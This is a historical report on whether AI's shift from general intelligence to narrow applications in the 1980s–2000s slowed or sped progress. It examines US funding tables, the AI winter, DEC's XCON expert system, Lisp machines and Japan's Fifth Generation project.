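# Did AI's turn from general intelligence to narrow applications (1980s–2000s) slow or speed its progress?

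## What the turn was, and how to judge its effect

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with machines that understand language, learn, reason and solve problems. The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Many of its founders hoped for general AI, a machine with the broad range of human mental abilities, and some expected it soon. In 1960 Herbert Simon forecast that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation (Thomas Haigh, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Communications of the ACM, 2023).

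By 1985, the end of Simon's 25-year forecast, most AI researchers were working on something other than general intelligence. Between the early 1980s and the late 2000s, the field mainly produced narrow applications, systems that do one bounded task such as configuring computers, transcribing speech or reading cheques. AI researchers still disagree about whether this turn slowed or sped up the growth of AI's capability, meaning how well AI systems perform on tasks.

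### Rules and statistics

For most of its first three decades the field relied on symbolic AI, in which programs reason with symbols, rules and logic that people have written by hand. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) retells an old classroom example that shows why this is difficult. "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" look alike but have different grammar. To work out that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second, a symbolic program needs the fact that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. It needs a vast number of similar facts to handle other sentences.

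In statistical learning, a researcher chooses a form of model and a computer fits the model's numbers to data, so nobody has to write the facts down. Given enough English text, such a program can estimate how often "fruit flies" appears as a noun without being given facts about insects. A language model is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. A neural network is a statistical model made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the outputs fit the examples.

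An expert system is a form of symbolic AI that applies rules programmers have drawn from human specialists in one field. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used such rules to diagnose blood infections.

The main dates of the turn, from the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) and from Haigh, are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The US Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment, which ties military research money to military uses |
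| 1973 | James Lighthill delivers a sceptical report on AI to Britain's Science Research Council |
| 1983 | DARPA, the US military's research agency, announces Strategic Computing, a program to develop faster computers and AI for military uses |
| 1986 | Combined attendance at AI conferences peaks; David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish a method for training neural networks with several layers |
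| 1988 | Judea Pearl publishes *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* |
| c. 1992 | Statistical parsing enters the mainstream of language processing |
| 1995 | Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig publish a textbook that gives special attention to probability |
| c. 1999 | Combined conference attendance reaches its low point |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network by Hinton and two students, far outperforms its rivals in the ImageNet image-recognition contest |

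### Four changes under one name

"The turn" is a single label for changes in aims, funding, methods and how researchers judged each other's work. These changes had different causes and happened at different times.

AI's aims began to narrow before the 1980s. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, dates the field's fragmentation to the 1970s. It fragmented, he argues, because more people joined, more problems turned out to contain deep problems of their own, and researchers found it hard enough to keep up with their own area. Funders did not have to order this specialization. Some researchers also chose narrow tasks in pursuit of broader aims. The Stanford program DENDRAL, begun in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules, but its makers had set out to explore how a machine might reason scientifically, using chemistry as the test case.

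The change in funding is easier to date. In the 1960s ARPA, as DARPA was then called, supported a few laboratories with hardly any conditions. Project MAC at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. The Mansfield Amendment of November 1969 limited the basic research the Department of Defense could fund to work of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Haigh dates this legislation to 1973, but this report follows the National Research Council, which gives the number of the act and the day it passed. Funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell as a result, but they faced more demands for interim reports and tangible results, and program managers now had to justify AI by its immediate military use.

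According to Haigh, the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but opposed the attempt to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The report's effect in the United States is uncertain. The National Research Council credits it with prompting a Pentagon review that moved money out of robotics and toward "mission-oriented" work, but also cites the computer scientist Saul Amarel, who said the report had no effect there.

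Methods changed later, from the mid-1980s. Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which link beliefs to observations and update the strength of each belief as data arrive. Speech and language researchers adopted statistical methods at about the same time. Attendance figures that the AI Index (2017) collected from a sample of conferences also suggest that interest moved from symbolic reasoning to machine learning over the longer run.

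The last change was in what counted as evidence of progress. In 1971 Terry Winograd at MIT presented SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of coloured blocks in fluent English, and textbooks reprinted its dialogue for decades. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) reports that Winograd later said the dialogue had been carefully scripted and the program never worked reliably, even on its blocks. In a common-task evaluation, a funder gives all teams the same data and scores them on the same hidden test, which makes it much harder to pass off such a demonstration as progress. DARPA organised annual tests of this general kind for speech recognition after 1984. The National Research Council found that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, but added that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried.

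These changes did not always occur together. Expert systems had bounded aims and attracted funding for applied work, but ran on hand-written rules. IBM's speech group, funded by the company, used statistics on a bounded task from the 1970s but did not regard its work as AI. Cyc, an attempt begun in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge in symbolic form, kept a general aim throughout the turn. So neither the later success of statistics nor the troubles of expert systems is by itself evidence for or against narrow aims.

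### Was there a funding drought?

Money for AI did not dry up in the United States in the mid-1980s, so one popular explanation of the turn, that a lack of funding forced researchers to take whatever practical work they could find, is wrong for that time and place. The following figures show federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, in millions of dollars. They come from tables that Goldstein compiled in 1992 and the National Research Council reprinted.

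| Year | Basic research | Applied research | Total | Applied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 58% |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94 | 157.1 | 60% |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 | 68% |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257 | 67% |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 | 69% |

Applied research tripled, but basic research almost doubled too. Even without Strategic Computing, the applied share rises from 22% to 46%, and the total grows from $56.6 million to $159 million. Leaving the program out tests whether the rising share only reflects bookkeeping, since the government budgeted the whole program as applied research and the National Research Council itself calls such categories somewhat arbitrary.

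The shift to applications thus took place during a boom, when basic research received more money but a smaller share of the total. Anyone who argues that applied work deprived general AI of funding in these years has to account for the extra $42 million a year for basic research. Part of the explanation may be that basic research is not always research on general intelligence. Basic research on computer vision, for example, still addresses one bounded problem. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, recalls that after the boom funders favoured specific areas, such as image understanding, language processing and planning, over more general approaches. Research in these areas is far removed from both finished products and general intelligence.

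The first sign of a decline came in 1988, when DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million. The total held steady only because agencies outside the Department of Defense raised their spending from $26.5 million to $35 million. The decline was clearer in the 1990s, when DARPA's information sciences budget, which contained its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. This is an imperfect measure, because the same budget also paid for microelectronics and software development. More money was available for applied work. DARPA's Intelligent Systems and Software program, which also covered more than AI, received roughly $60 million in 1995.

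An AI winter is a period when work called AI attracts less money and interest. The Yale professor Drew McDermott used the phrase at a conference panel in 1984, while the boom was still growing, to describe a worst case in which companies lost interest and everyone renamed their projects. Haigh argues that roughly this happened at the end of the decade, and that the slump lasted about twenty years. Senator says it ended by the mid-1990s and counts an earlier winter from the mid-1970s to 1980. Haigh's evidence against the earlier winter is fairly strong, because membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Elite laboratories may have struggled in those years, but the field as a whole was growing quickly.

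Conference attendance is the usual measure of the later winter. It dropped sharply after 1986, reached its low around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, by which time the field had spread from two general conferences to about a dozen specialised ones. These figures need some care, because the crowds of the 1980s included companies selling products as well as researchers, and much of the decline came from those companies leaving. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, writes that the expert-systems boom swelled both the trade show and attendance at the national conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The association still counted 5,588 paying attendees in 1988. Its profit from exhibits fell from $380,086 in 1987 to $11,093 in 1992, and the minutes of AAAI (1993) record that exhibit revenue again fell sharply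 and that membership had fallen for two years.

Research and teaching held up better than the trade show. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers, although grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers. Many AI ideas also stayed in use under other names. Companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic", and neural network researchers preferred to speak of machine learning. A drop in work labeled AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that less was being done to advance the field. AI-related patents in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, helped by looser rules on patenting algorithms.

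### Three answers

Some of the best-known people in the field thought the turn was a mistake. Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1991 that nobody talked any more about reproducing all of human intelligence and that there was "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Nils Nilsson of Stanford urged a return to programs of general competence in his 1995 essay "Eye on the Prize", and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders, complained about the state of the field in the early 2000s. Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, called on researchers to return to AI's original mission by building integrated systems. Sloman worried that the fragments might never fit together.

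These critics did not agree on a remedy. Brooks wanted robots to react directly to their surroundings, without a symbolic model of the world, and so rejected much of what Minsky and Nilsson had built. The company Brooks founded with students later sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners, a very narrow application.

The critics have a stronger argument when they point to the by-products of research on general intelligence. Researchers who wanted machines to reason needed a language for manipulating symbols, so they created LISP in the late 1950s. LISP required automatic memory management, which later spread to mainstream languages such as Java. The National Research Council treats this as typical of what people have to invent when they work on very hard problems. Research confined to bounded tasks might have produced fewer such inventions, though nobody has counted them.

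The opposite view is that the turn gave AI rigour and methods that worked. Russell, for instance, credits Pearl with bringing researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps to a probabilistic approach within a few years. Russell and Norvig offer more evidence of a change in methods than of a change in aims. Their textbook took the "intelligent agent" as its unifying theme, a concept broad enough to cover anything from a thermostat to a machine that weighs uncertain outcomes.

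Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, admits that the young field of AI established itself by "vigorously attacking and excluding" rivals, including neural networks and even probability theory. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, and Haigh found that the other major textbooks of the time covered only symbolic methods. On Haigh's account, the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ones. This weakens the case that the turn slowed progress, because if the leading laboratories had kept their general aim in 1985, they would most likely have pursued it with more hand-written rules.

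A third position, which Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton have argued in different forms, is that research priorities made little difference because the speed and price of computers determined how fast AI advanced. Better methods can partly substitute for compute, the amount of calculation used to build or run a system. Researchers can measure this algorithmic progress by how much less compute a system needs to reach the same result. If faster machines account for nearly all the gains, the turn did little to slow or speed progress.

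### Questions to put to each case

"The turn cost decades" is a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened had a past choice been different. Nobody can rerun the 1980s, but the history of particular projects can make some versions of the claim more believable than others. It helps to ask the same things each time:

- Was the better idea known? If nobody had yet thought of the method that later worked, a change of priorities could have helped only by leading someone to find it sooner. If the method was in print and the field ignored it, the charge of neglect is much more serious.
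- Could affordable machines run it? A method may work in principle and still need more calculation than any laboratory could buy. In that case extra researchers would have gained little until prices fell.
- Did the data exist? Statistical methods need examples, and before the web it was hard to find large amounts of text in machine-readable form. Narrow projects sometimes created the collections that later and more general systems needed.
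- Would someone else have funded it anyway? When civilian agencies made up for DARPA's cut in 1988, the decision of one funder mattered less than it seems to when one looks at that funder alone. The same holds where a company was ready to pay for work that a government had dropped.

A delay caused by the turn is most plausible where an idea was known, the machines and data it needed were obtainable, and nobody would fund it. Such cases may be rare. Even then, one has to consider what the same people achieved with the same money on other work.

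The effect also depends on which capability is being judged, and when. A rule-based system can save a manufacturer money for years but contribute nothing to any later general system. That is progress in narrow capability at the time, and possibly a loss for general capability afterwards. Narrow work can also help general capability later. Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits because the US Postal Service wanted to read ZIP codes automatically. Two of the researchers behind that work, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, later shared a Turing Award with Hinton for the methods that most current AI depends on.

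## Expert systems and the market collapse of the late 1980s

Expert systems were the first AI programs that large companies bought in quantity. The best documented is XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to work out how to assemble its VAX computers. Customers could choose from hundreds of components, so most of DEC's machines were one of a kind. For every order, someone had to check that no part was missing and decide where each part went. DEC had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for this job. In December 1978 it began working with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who called his program R1 before DEC renamed it XCON.

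### How the program worked

An expert system has a store of facts, a store of if-then rules and an inference engine, the program that applies the rules to the facts. XCON's facts describe the parts on the order and whatever it has assembled so far. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) explains that the engine repeats a short cycle. The engine finds every rule whose conditions match the current facts, picks one and carries out its actions, which usually add, delete or change facts. Different rules then match on the next cycle. If a rule and a more specialised version of it both match, the engine picks the specialised one.

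The rules for power supplies are a small example. Suppose XCON has just placed a unibus adaptor, which connects peripheral devices to the processor, in a cabinet. The adaptor needs a power supply and an H7101 regulator, and the customer has ordered neither.

| Cycle | Situation | Rule the engine applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The adaptor is in place and there is room for a power supply, but none is available | If a unit needs a power supply and none is available, add one of the right voltage and frequency to the order |
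| 2 | A power supply is available, but no regulator | If the unit is a unibus adaptor and no H7101 is available, add one to the order |
| 3 | Both parts are available | If the unit is a unibus adaptor and both parts are available, put both in the cabinet |
| 4 | Nothing is left to fit | If no other rule for this subtask applies, leave the subtask |

In cycles 2 and 3, a more general rule that puts any available power supply in the cabinet also matches. If the engine had picked that rule, the adaptor would have lacked its regulator.

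XCON worked forwards from the order to a finished layout and rarely had to undo a step. It used trial and error only when packing circuit boards into boxes. MYCIN, the medical program, worked backwards from a possible cause of an infection. It looked for rules that would establish that cause, then followed their conditions back to the patient's data.

### XCON's record

The first version had about 250 rules and took three months of one person's work. By April 1979 it could configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules. McDermott notes with some surprise in *The Formative Years* that the special cases had needed twice as many rules as the basic task.

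That autumn six experts checked XCON's output on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out. DEC put the program to regular use in January 1980, with less impressive results. Between May and December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. About a fifth of these reports were misunderstandings, and others came from typing errors or wrong component data. Wrong or missing rules accounted for about two fifths of the reports, or roughly one order in six. McDermott attributed this to the program having so far run on only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

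XCON did get better. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the same annual saving, while a University of Auckland course text cites DEC for a figure of about $40 million. These figures are all second-hand, and it is unclear whether the savings are net of what DEC spent on the system. They are good evidence that XCON paid for itself, but not of how much it earned DEC.

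### Why the rules became expensive

McDermott got XCON ready for use with less than one person-year of work, but DEC set up a group of 12 people to maintain it. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, Polit judges that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. He gives no dollar figure, but the rule counts indicate the workload. XCON had 850 rules at the end of 1980 and 2,500 by 1984. By 1987 it had 6,200, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of them changed every year, which works out to about 60 a week.

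Much of this work was unavoidable, because DEC kept bringing out new computers and components. Some of it arose because the experts could not list everything they knew in advance and usually remembered a constraint only when they saw the program break it. For two subtasks they insisted they had told McDermott everything relevant, so he wrote conventional routines instead of rules. They were wrong, and he had to redo both. Users also changed their minds about what they wanted. One of the main reasons for building XCON was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, but the factories preferred to assemble what they had and ask the customer about the rest.

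Adding rules one at a time also made the program harder to follow. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote XCON and cut it from 750 rules to about 500, although the new version could do more. The team removed about 150 rules by eliminating duplicates, replacing several special rules with one general rule or simplifying the method. McDermott thought such tangles were likely "given our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn", and expected that one rewrite would not be enough. By the end of the year, new features and corrections had added 350 rules.

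This early growth was still manageable. McDermott reports that the team could add two large, unplanned features with almost no change to the existing rules. By the time XCON had grown by several thousand more rules, DEC was moving it to a new rule language, RIME, hoping to make it easier to maintain.

John McCarthy, the creator of LISP, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete or too narrow to use. XCON's design helps explain why. Its rules referred to 84 subtasks by name, but the program had no description of what any subtask was for. If an order fell outside the rules, XCON had no wider knowledge of computers to help it work out an answer. Cyc's developers hoped to fix this weakness with a vast store of everyday facts.

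### From Stanford to the software market

XCON was written for one company, in a rule language developed at Carnegie Mellon with DARPA money. Many of the products that other companies could buy descended from work at Stanford. DENDRAL, Stanford's chemistry program, took almost ten years to develop and rivalled expert chemists on certain classes of compound. MYCIN, which Stanford developed between 1972 and 1980, went further by separating the medical rules from the inference engine, so the engine could also run rules about other subjects. The engine without its medical rules, called "Empty MYCIN" or EMYCIN, became the model for commercial shells, which were inference engines sold without rules so that customers could add their own. The National Research Council reports that companies wanted them partly to preserve the knowledge of skilled employees who were about to retire or lose their jobs.

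The early companies drew on a small circle of people. In a transcript from the Computer History Museum (2020), Brian McCune recalls that he and his colleagues left Systems Control, an offshoot of the Stanford Research Institute, to start one of these companies, ADS, in late 1979. A group at Systems Control was building a program to track submarines. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's founders, and his wife, Penny Nii, had begun that project.

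Selling shells was easier than getting finished systems into daily use. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) describe their program as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever become operational. This is their impression rather than a count, but they were running such a system near the height of the boom.

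### Lisp machines

Most American AI laboratories programmed in LISP, which ran slowly on ordinary computers because their processors needed extra instructions to check data types as a program ran and to reclaim memory it no longer used. In the 1970s, engineers at MIT's AI laboratory built a single-user computer with hardware for both tasks. Symbolics and Lisp Machines, Inc. spun out of the laboratory around 1980 to sell such computers, and Xerox and Texas Instruments also entered the market. A Lisp machine cost tens of thousands of dollars, but programmers liked it, and during the boom companies that wanted to build expert systems were willing to pay.

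The special hardware soon lost its advantage. Makers of general workstations, such as Sun, sold to engineers and scientists in many fields, so they could spread the cost of faster processors over many more machines than Symbolics could. Better compilers let LISP run well on these workstations too. A company that only wanted to use a finished expert system could do without LISP altogether.

In 1980, for example, XCON needed about 15 minutes of processor time per order on a VAX, with an inference engine written in LISP. DEC wanted less than two minutes. Charles Forgy, the engine's principal designer, began rewriting it in BLISS, a conventional programming language, and timing tests suggested that the new version would take about 1.5 minutes on the same model of computer. A tenfold gain from software alone left little reason to buy special hardware for running rules.

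Lisp Machines, Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics followed in 1993. By then, the market for expert-system shells had moved to cheaper computers. The National Research Council's count of 56 shells for 1992 lists 40 for IBM-compatible PCs or the Macintosh, 12 for mainframes, 4 for Unix machines and none for Lisp machines.

### What collapsed and what survived

Start-ups struggled along with the hardware makers. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that as sales slumped, investors stopped funding new AI companies, and groups inside large firms could no longer gain money or respect by calling their work AI. Government support also weakened when Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut its spending on expert systems.

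Rules remained useful. In 1990, well into the slump, the snack company Frito-Lay introduced SAX, a program that used rules and mathematical methods to find inventory errors. Ownby (1996), in *Modeling Complex Business Logic In The Development Of Enterprise Solutions*, reports that SAX served 13,000 salespeople and 1,000 sales managers. His title uses the newer label, "business logic". Some AI companies also did well. Gensym, founded in 1986, built a substantial business on its tool for developing intelligent systems. Trilogy, one of whose founders had learned about XCON at Stanford, sold software that applied rules to marketing.

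Liebowitz estimated in a 1997 review, cited by the National Research Council, that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use. The North American market for them was worth about $250 million a year, roughly 70% of all commercial AI sales. These estimates leave out the many small rule systems inside other software. Ten years after the crash ended a wave of investment, companies were still using expert systems, which made up most of what they bought as AI.

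### Did the boom hold back learning methods?

The boom may have done harm by drawing talented people away from research on learning. Polit's account gives this some support. Trained AI researchers were scarce, and groups within DEC competed for them. One of the main groups depended on other departments for funding, which favoured short projects with quick results.

But DEC met much of its need by training its own staff, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. The programme was not meant to train researchers, and most of its students would probably not have worked on machine learning otherwise. The researchers whom companies did hire came mainly from laboratories that favoured symbolic AI. Haigh credits the revival of neural networks largely to people outside those laboratories, who had trained in psychology, physics and electrical engineering. Expert-system companies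 had less reason to recruit them. The boom may have done more harm by attracting students who had not yet chosen a method, though neural networks had lost their standing in computer science before the boom began.

Haigh suggests the opposite, that the failure of expert systems made room for other ideas, but several of those ideas predate the crash. By 1984, IBM had a statistical system that could transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Pearl had begun work on Bayesian networks, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had published their training method, before the crash. The crash may explain why AI departments became more willing to teach and use these methods in the 1990s, but processors and storage were also becoming much cheaper, which would have helped statistical methods in any case. The shortage of grants after the crash may also have kept some young researchers from working on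 learning. On balance, the crash probably led the field to accept these methods somewhat earlier than it otherwise would have.

Rules were also arguably a reasonable bet in 1980. XCON would have had very few examples from which to learn its task. Much of the knowledge existed only in experts' heads, and even a basic list of component properties took three months' work to compile, partly because much of the information was not machine-readable. The 80,000 orders XCON had processed by 1986 might have made a useful training set, but they existed because DEC had built a rule-based system first. Computing power was also limited. IBM's speech system needed a mainframe overnight to process a single sentence.

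Limited computing power also held back more ambitious symbolic methods. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems* that programs that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large practical problems, and that only researchers used them. Programs that used rules supplied by experts skipped most of that reasoning, so they could do useful work on the computers of the day.

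This defence is strongest for tasks like configuring computers, where the manufacturer's engineers know the constraints and an almost correct answer can leave a customer without a vital cable. It is weaker for medicine, where the evidence is often uncertain. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but Haigh writes that they calculated it from "arbitrarily assigned rules". The success of rules at DEC also doesn't justify textbooks that left out the alternatives. DEC had orders to fill and had to choose a method that worked in 1980, but a research field could have kept pursuing several at once.

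## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Engineers had counted four generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to very-large-scale chips, so MITI called its project Fifth Generation Computer Systems. A new laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), led the research under Kazuhiro Fuchi. Fuchi's group committed to one method, logic programming, and to special machines to run it.

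Like the companies in the expert-systems boom, ICOT relied on symbolic AI, but it had no customers to satisfy and received government money for more than a decade. If commercial pressure was what kept symbolic AI from going further, ICOT should have done better than those companies.

### What a logic program does

A logic program is a list of facts and rules. To run it, a user asks a question and the computer looks for an answer that follows from the list. Here is a small program in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language:

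```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, carla).
parent(bob, dan).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

In the first three lines, Ann is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Carla and Dan. The last line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. The ":-" means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and".

If a user asks for Ann's grandchildren, Prolog starts from the grandparent rule, looks for a child of Ann, finds Bob, looks for a child of Bob and answers "Carla". If the user wants another answer, Prolog returns to its last choice, drops Carla and finds Dan. Programmers call this backtracking. The programmer only has to define what a grandparent is, because Prolog supplies the search.

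The rule doesn't require the computer to try Carla before Dan, so two processors could try them at the same time. A large program might have enough alternatives to keep a thousand processors busy. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, an essay from the project's early years, Kowalski gave this potential for parallel computing as one reason for choosing logic. The rule's two conditions are harder to divide between processors, because the processors have to agree on who Y is.

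ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). An inference is roughly one step of matching a question to a fact or a rule, so finding Carla takes three inferences.

### The plan and the money

A MITI committee planned the project from 1979 to 1981 in well over a hundred meetings. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, explains in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993) that Japan had caught up with foreign computer technology and now wanted to contribute original science. According to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), MITI also hoped that logic programming, which researchers had developed mainly outside the United States, would let Japanese industry leapfrog its American rivals.

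The committee presented its plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The main goal was a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second. The fastest logic programming system of the day probably made fewer than 35,000, so even the lower target required a machine about three thousand times faster. The prototype would reason from large stores of knowledge, and a logic language would connect its hardware to its software.

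MITI paid for the project in three stages:

| Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Basic technology | ¥8.3 billion |
| 1985–88 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | ¥21.6 billion |
| 1989–92 | Full prototype and evaluation | ¥24.3 billion |

The project cost about ¥54 billion in total. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to $417 million, but JIPDEC's yearly dollar figures, which use approximate exchange rates for each period, add up to about $327 million. By either figure, the project was smaller than its reputation suggests. In 1988 it cost about $36 million, while US federal agencies spent $274 million on AI research. However, nearly all of the Japanese money went to one approach.

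### Giving up Prolog

ICOT's researchers began with Prolog but could not use it for the parallel machines. Prolog had no good way to describe processes that run side by side and wait for each other's results, and the researchers thought its backtracking was too complicated to run efficiently on many processors. So Kazunori Ueda designed a simpler logic language, GHC, which became the core of the project's main language, KL1.

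When several KL1 rules could apply, the computer picks one and permanently discards the others. A KL1 program modelled on the family example would answer "Carla" or "Dan", but not both. Furukawa admits this was a serious drawback, because automatic search was one of Prolog's most important features. His colleagues found ways to restore it, for example by having the program keep its own list of points to return to. These techniques worked, but they made programmers deal with the search again, which logic programming was supposed to spare them.

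In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, David Warren judged KL1 too low-level for most users and too high-level to be the system's bottom layer. He was not a neutral judge, because his group at Bristol had built a rival, Andorra-I, which combined Prolog's search with KL1's parallelism. In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire thought it was too early to know whether systems like Andorra-I would work on truly large problems.

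### The machines and their uses

ICOT first built the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-processor workstation for logic programs, and made about 100 of them for its researchers. It then designed five versions of a Parallel Inference Machine (PIM).

| Machine | Processors | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | 1 | about 35,000 |
| PSI-II | 1 | 330,000 |
| PIM/m | 256 | more than 100 million at peak |

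The project therefore reached the low end of its target speed range. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reports about 1,000 processors, but that total covers several machines. The PIM/m figure works out to about 400,000 inferences per second per processor, not much more than a PSI-II could make, although the two machines ran different languages. Most of the later gain came from using more processors. Furukawa warned that practical programs might run far below peak speed.

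Furukawa gave the example of a program for circuit routing, which means finding paths for the wires on a chip. The program ran 16 times as fast on 64 processors as on one, but this only about matched the speed of a high-end general-purpose computer. He expected a further twentyfold gain from one of the larger PIMs.

Another program aligned protein sequences to show where they resemble each other. It penalised each mismatch and gap, then looked for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. The computation grows exponentially with the number of sequences, so the researchers aligned three at a time, merged the results and improved them with a randomised search. Other programs proved theorems, analysed language and reasoned about legal cases.

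The most impressive software may have been PIMOS, the operating system for the parallel machines. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, puts its length at about 133,000 lines of KL1, a logic language. PIMOS proved wrong the critics who had said that logic languages were unsuitable for operating systems, which must constantly track changing conditions.

### The verdicts of 1992

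ICOT demonstrated its results at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992 and held an evaluation workshop alongside it. The *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* shows that the organisers mainly expected opinions from foreign scientists who had cooperated with the project. Shapiro (1992), whose programming language had influenced KL1, compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, because one speaker after another praised the project and urged them to keep ICOT open. *The Fifth Generation Project*, a retrospective by Shapiro, Warren and colleagues (1993) in Communications of the ACM, was no more independent, since its nine contributors included Fuchi, Furukawa and Ueda.

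Criticism from such a friendly group deserves particular attention. Shapiro judged that ICOT had met its technical goals and that its applications showed the practicality of logic programming, "but not its conclusive superiority". He blamed this partly on lack of time, but more on the applications being built by ICOT rather than by people who needed them. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, found the applications well made but thought that others had built similar ones on ordinary computers. Gallaire was disappointed that Japanese manufacturers were not using the results, although they had supplied staff and built hardware for the project. Even Bibel, who called the project an outstanding success, put its economic impact at close to zero.

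Bibel argued that a basic research project should not have to show economic results so soon. Fuchi had made a similar point long before the results were known, telling Creative Computing (1984) that the project's purpose was to develop basic technology and that companies could look after short-term benefits themselves. This defence is incomplete, though, because the project's supporters expected others to use the technology by 1992. Shapiro recalls hoping that commercial applications would be well on their way by then.

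Another defence is that ICOT trained a generation of researchers. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), which draws on his time there, describes engineers from rival companies working together, regular contact with universities and foreign scientists, and an unusually high proportion of staff earning doctorates. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) also credits the project with nurturing a generation of researchers in areas that Japan had not covered well. Tick calls his opinions unsubstantiated, but they are plausible given the laboratory's size, which Michard reports grew from about 40 researchers to about 200.

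This benefit did not depend much on the choice of logic programming. Tick himself says that manufacturers could presumably have gained the same experience in processor design from a more conventional machine. Training also conflicted with research, because most of the staff came from companies on three-year assignments. These assignments spread skills through industry but, as Warren points out, left ICOT without long-term continuity.

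### The response abroad

The project affected other countries before it had results to show. In response, Britain set up the Alvey Programme and the European Commission set up ESPRIT, while the American response included DARPA's Strategic Computing program. Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that the 1981 announcement set off a global AI arms race that lasted more than ten years. American experts described the project as an economic threat, although it had planned no commercial products. This helps explain why people later remembered it as a failure, since they were comparing it with a threat that other countries had largely imagined.

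The project changed how European governments organised research. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, writes that companies and universities had previously had little contact, and that collaboration between them became the standard form of government-funded research. He adds that this research was becoming increasingly applied and moving towards products. A Japanese project in basic research thus helped push European computing towards narrow applications.

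### Did the hardware fail, or the idea?

The hardware plan clearly failed. According to Warren, by 1992 RISC processors, which have simpler instruction sets, equalled or beat the PSI machines at running logic programs. He thought commercial parallel computers might also come close to the PIMs if someone moved ICOT's software to them. Like Lisp machines, ICOT's specialist computers had to compete with products that had a much larger market. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces Furukawa's estimate that the number of components on a chip quadrupled every three years, or grew a hundredfold in a decade. ICOT also used better chips, but each new design took years to complete.

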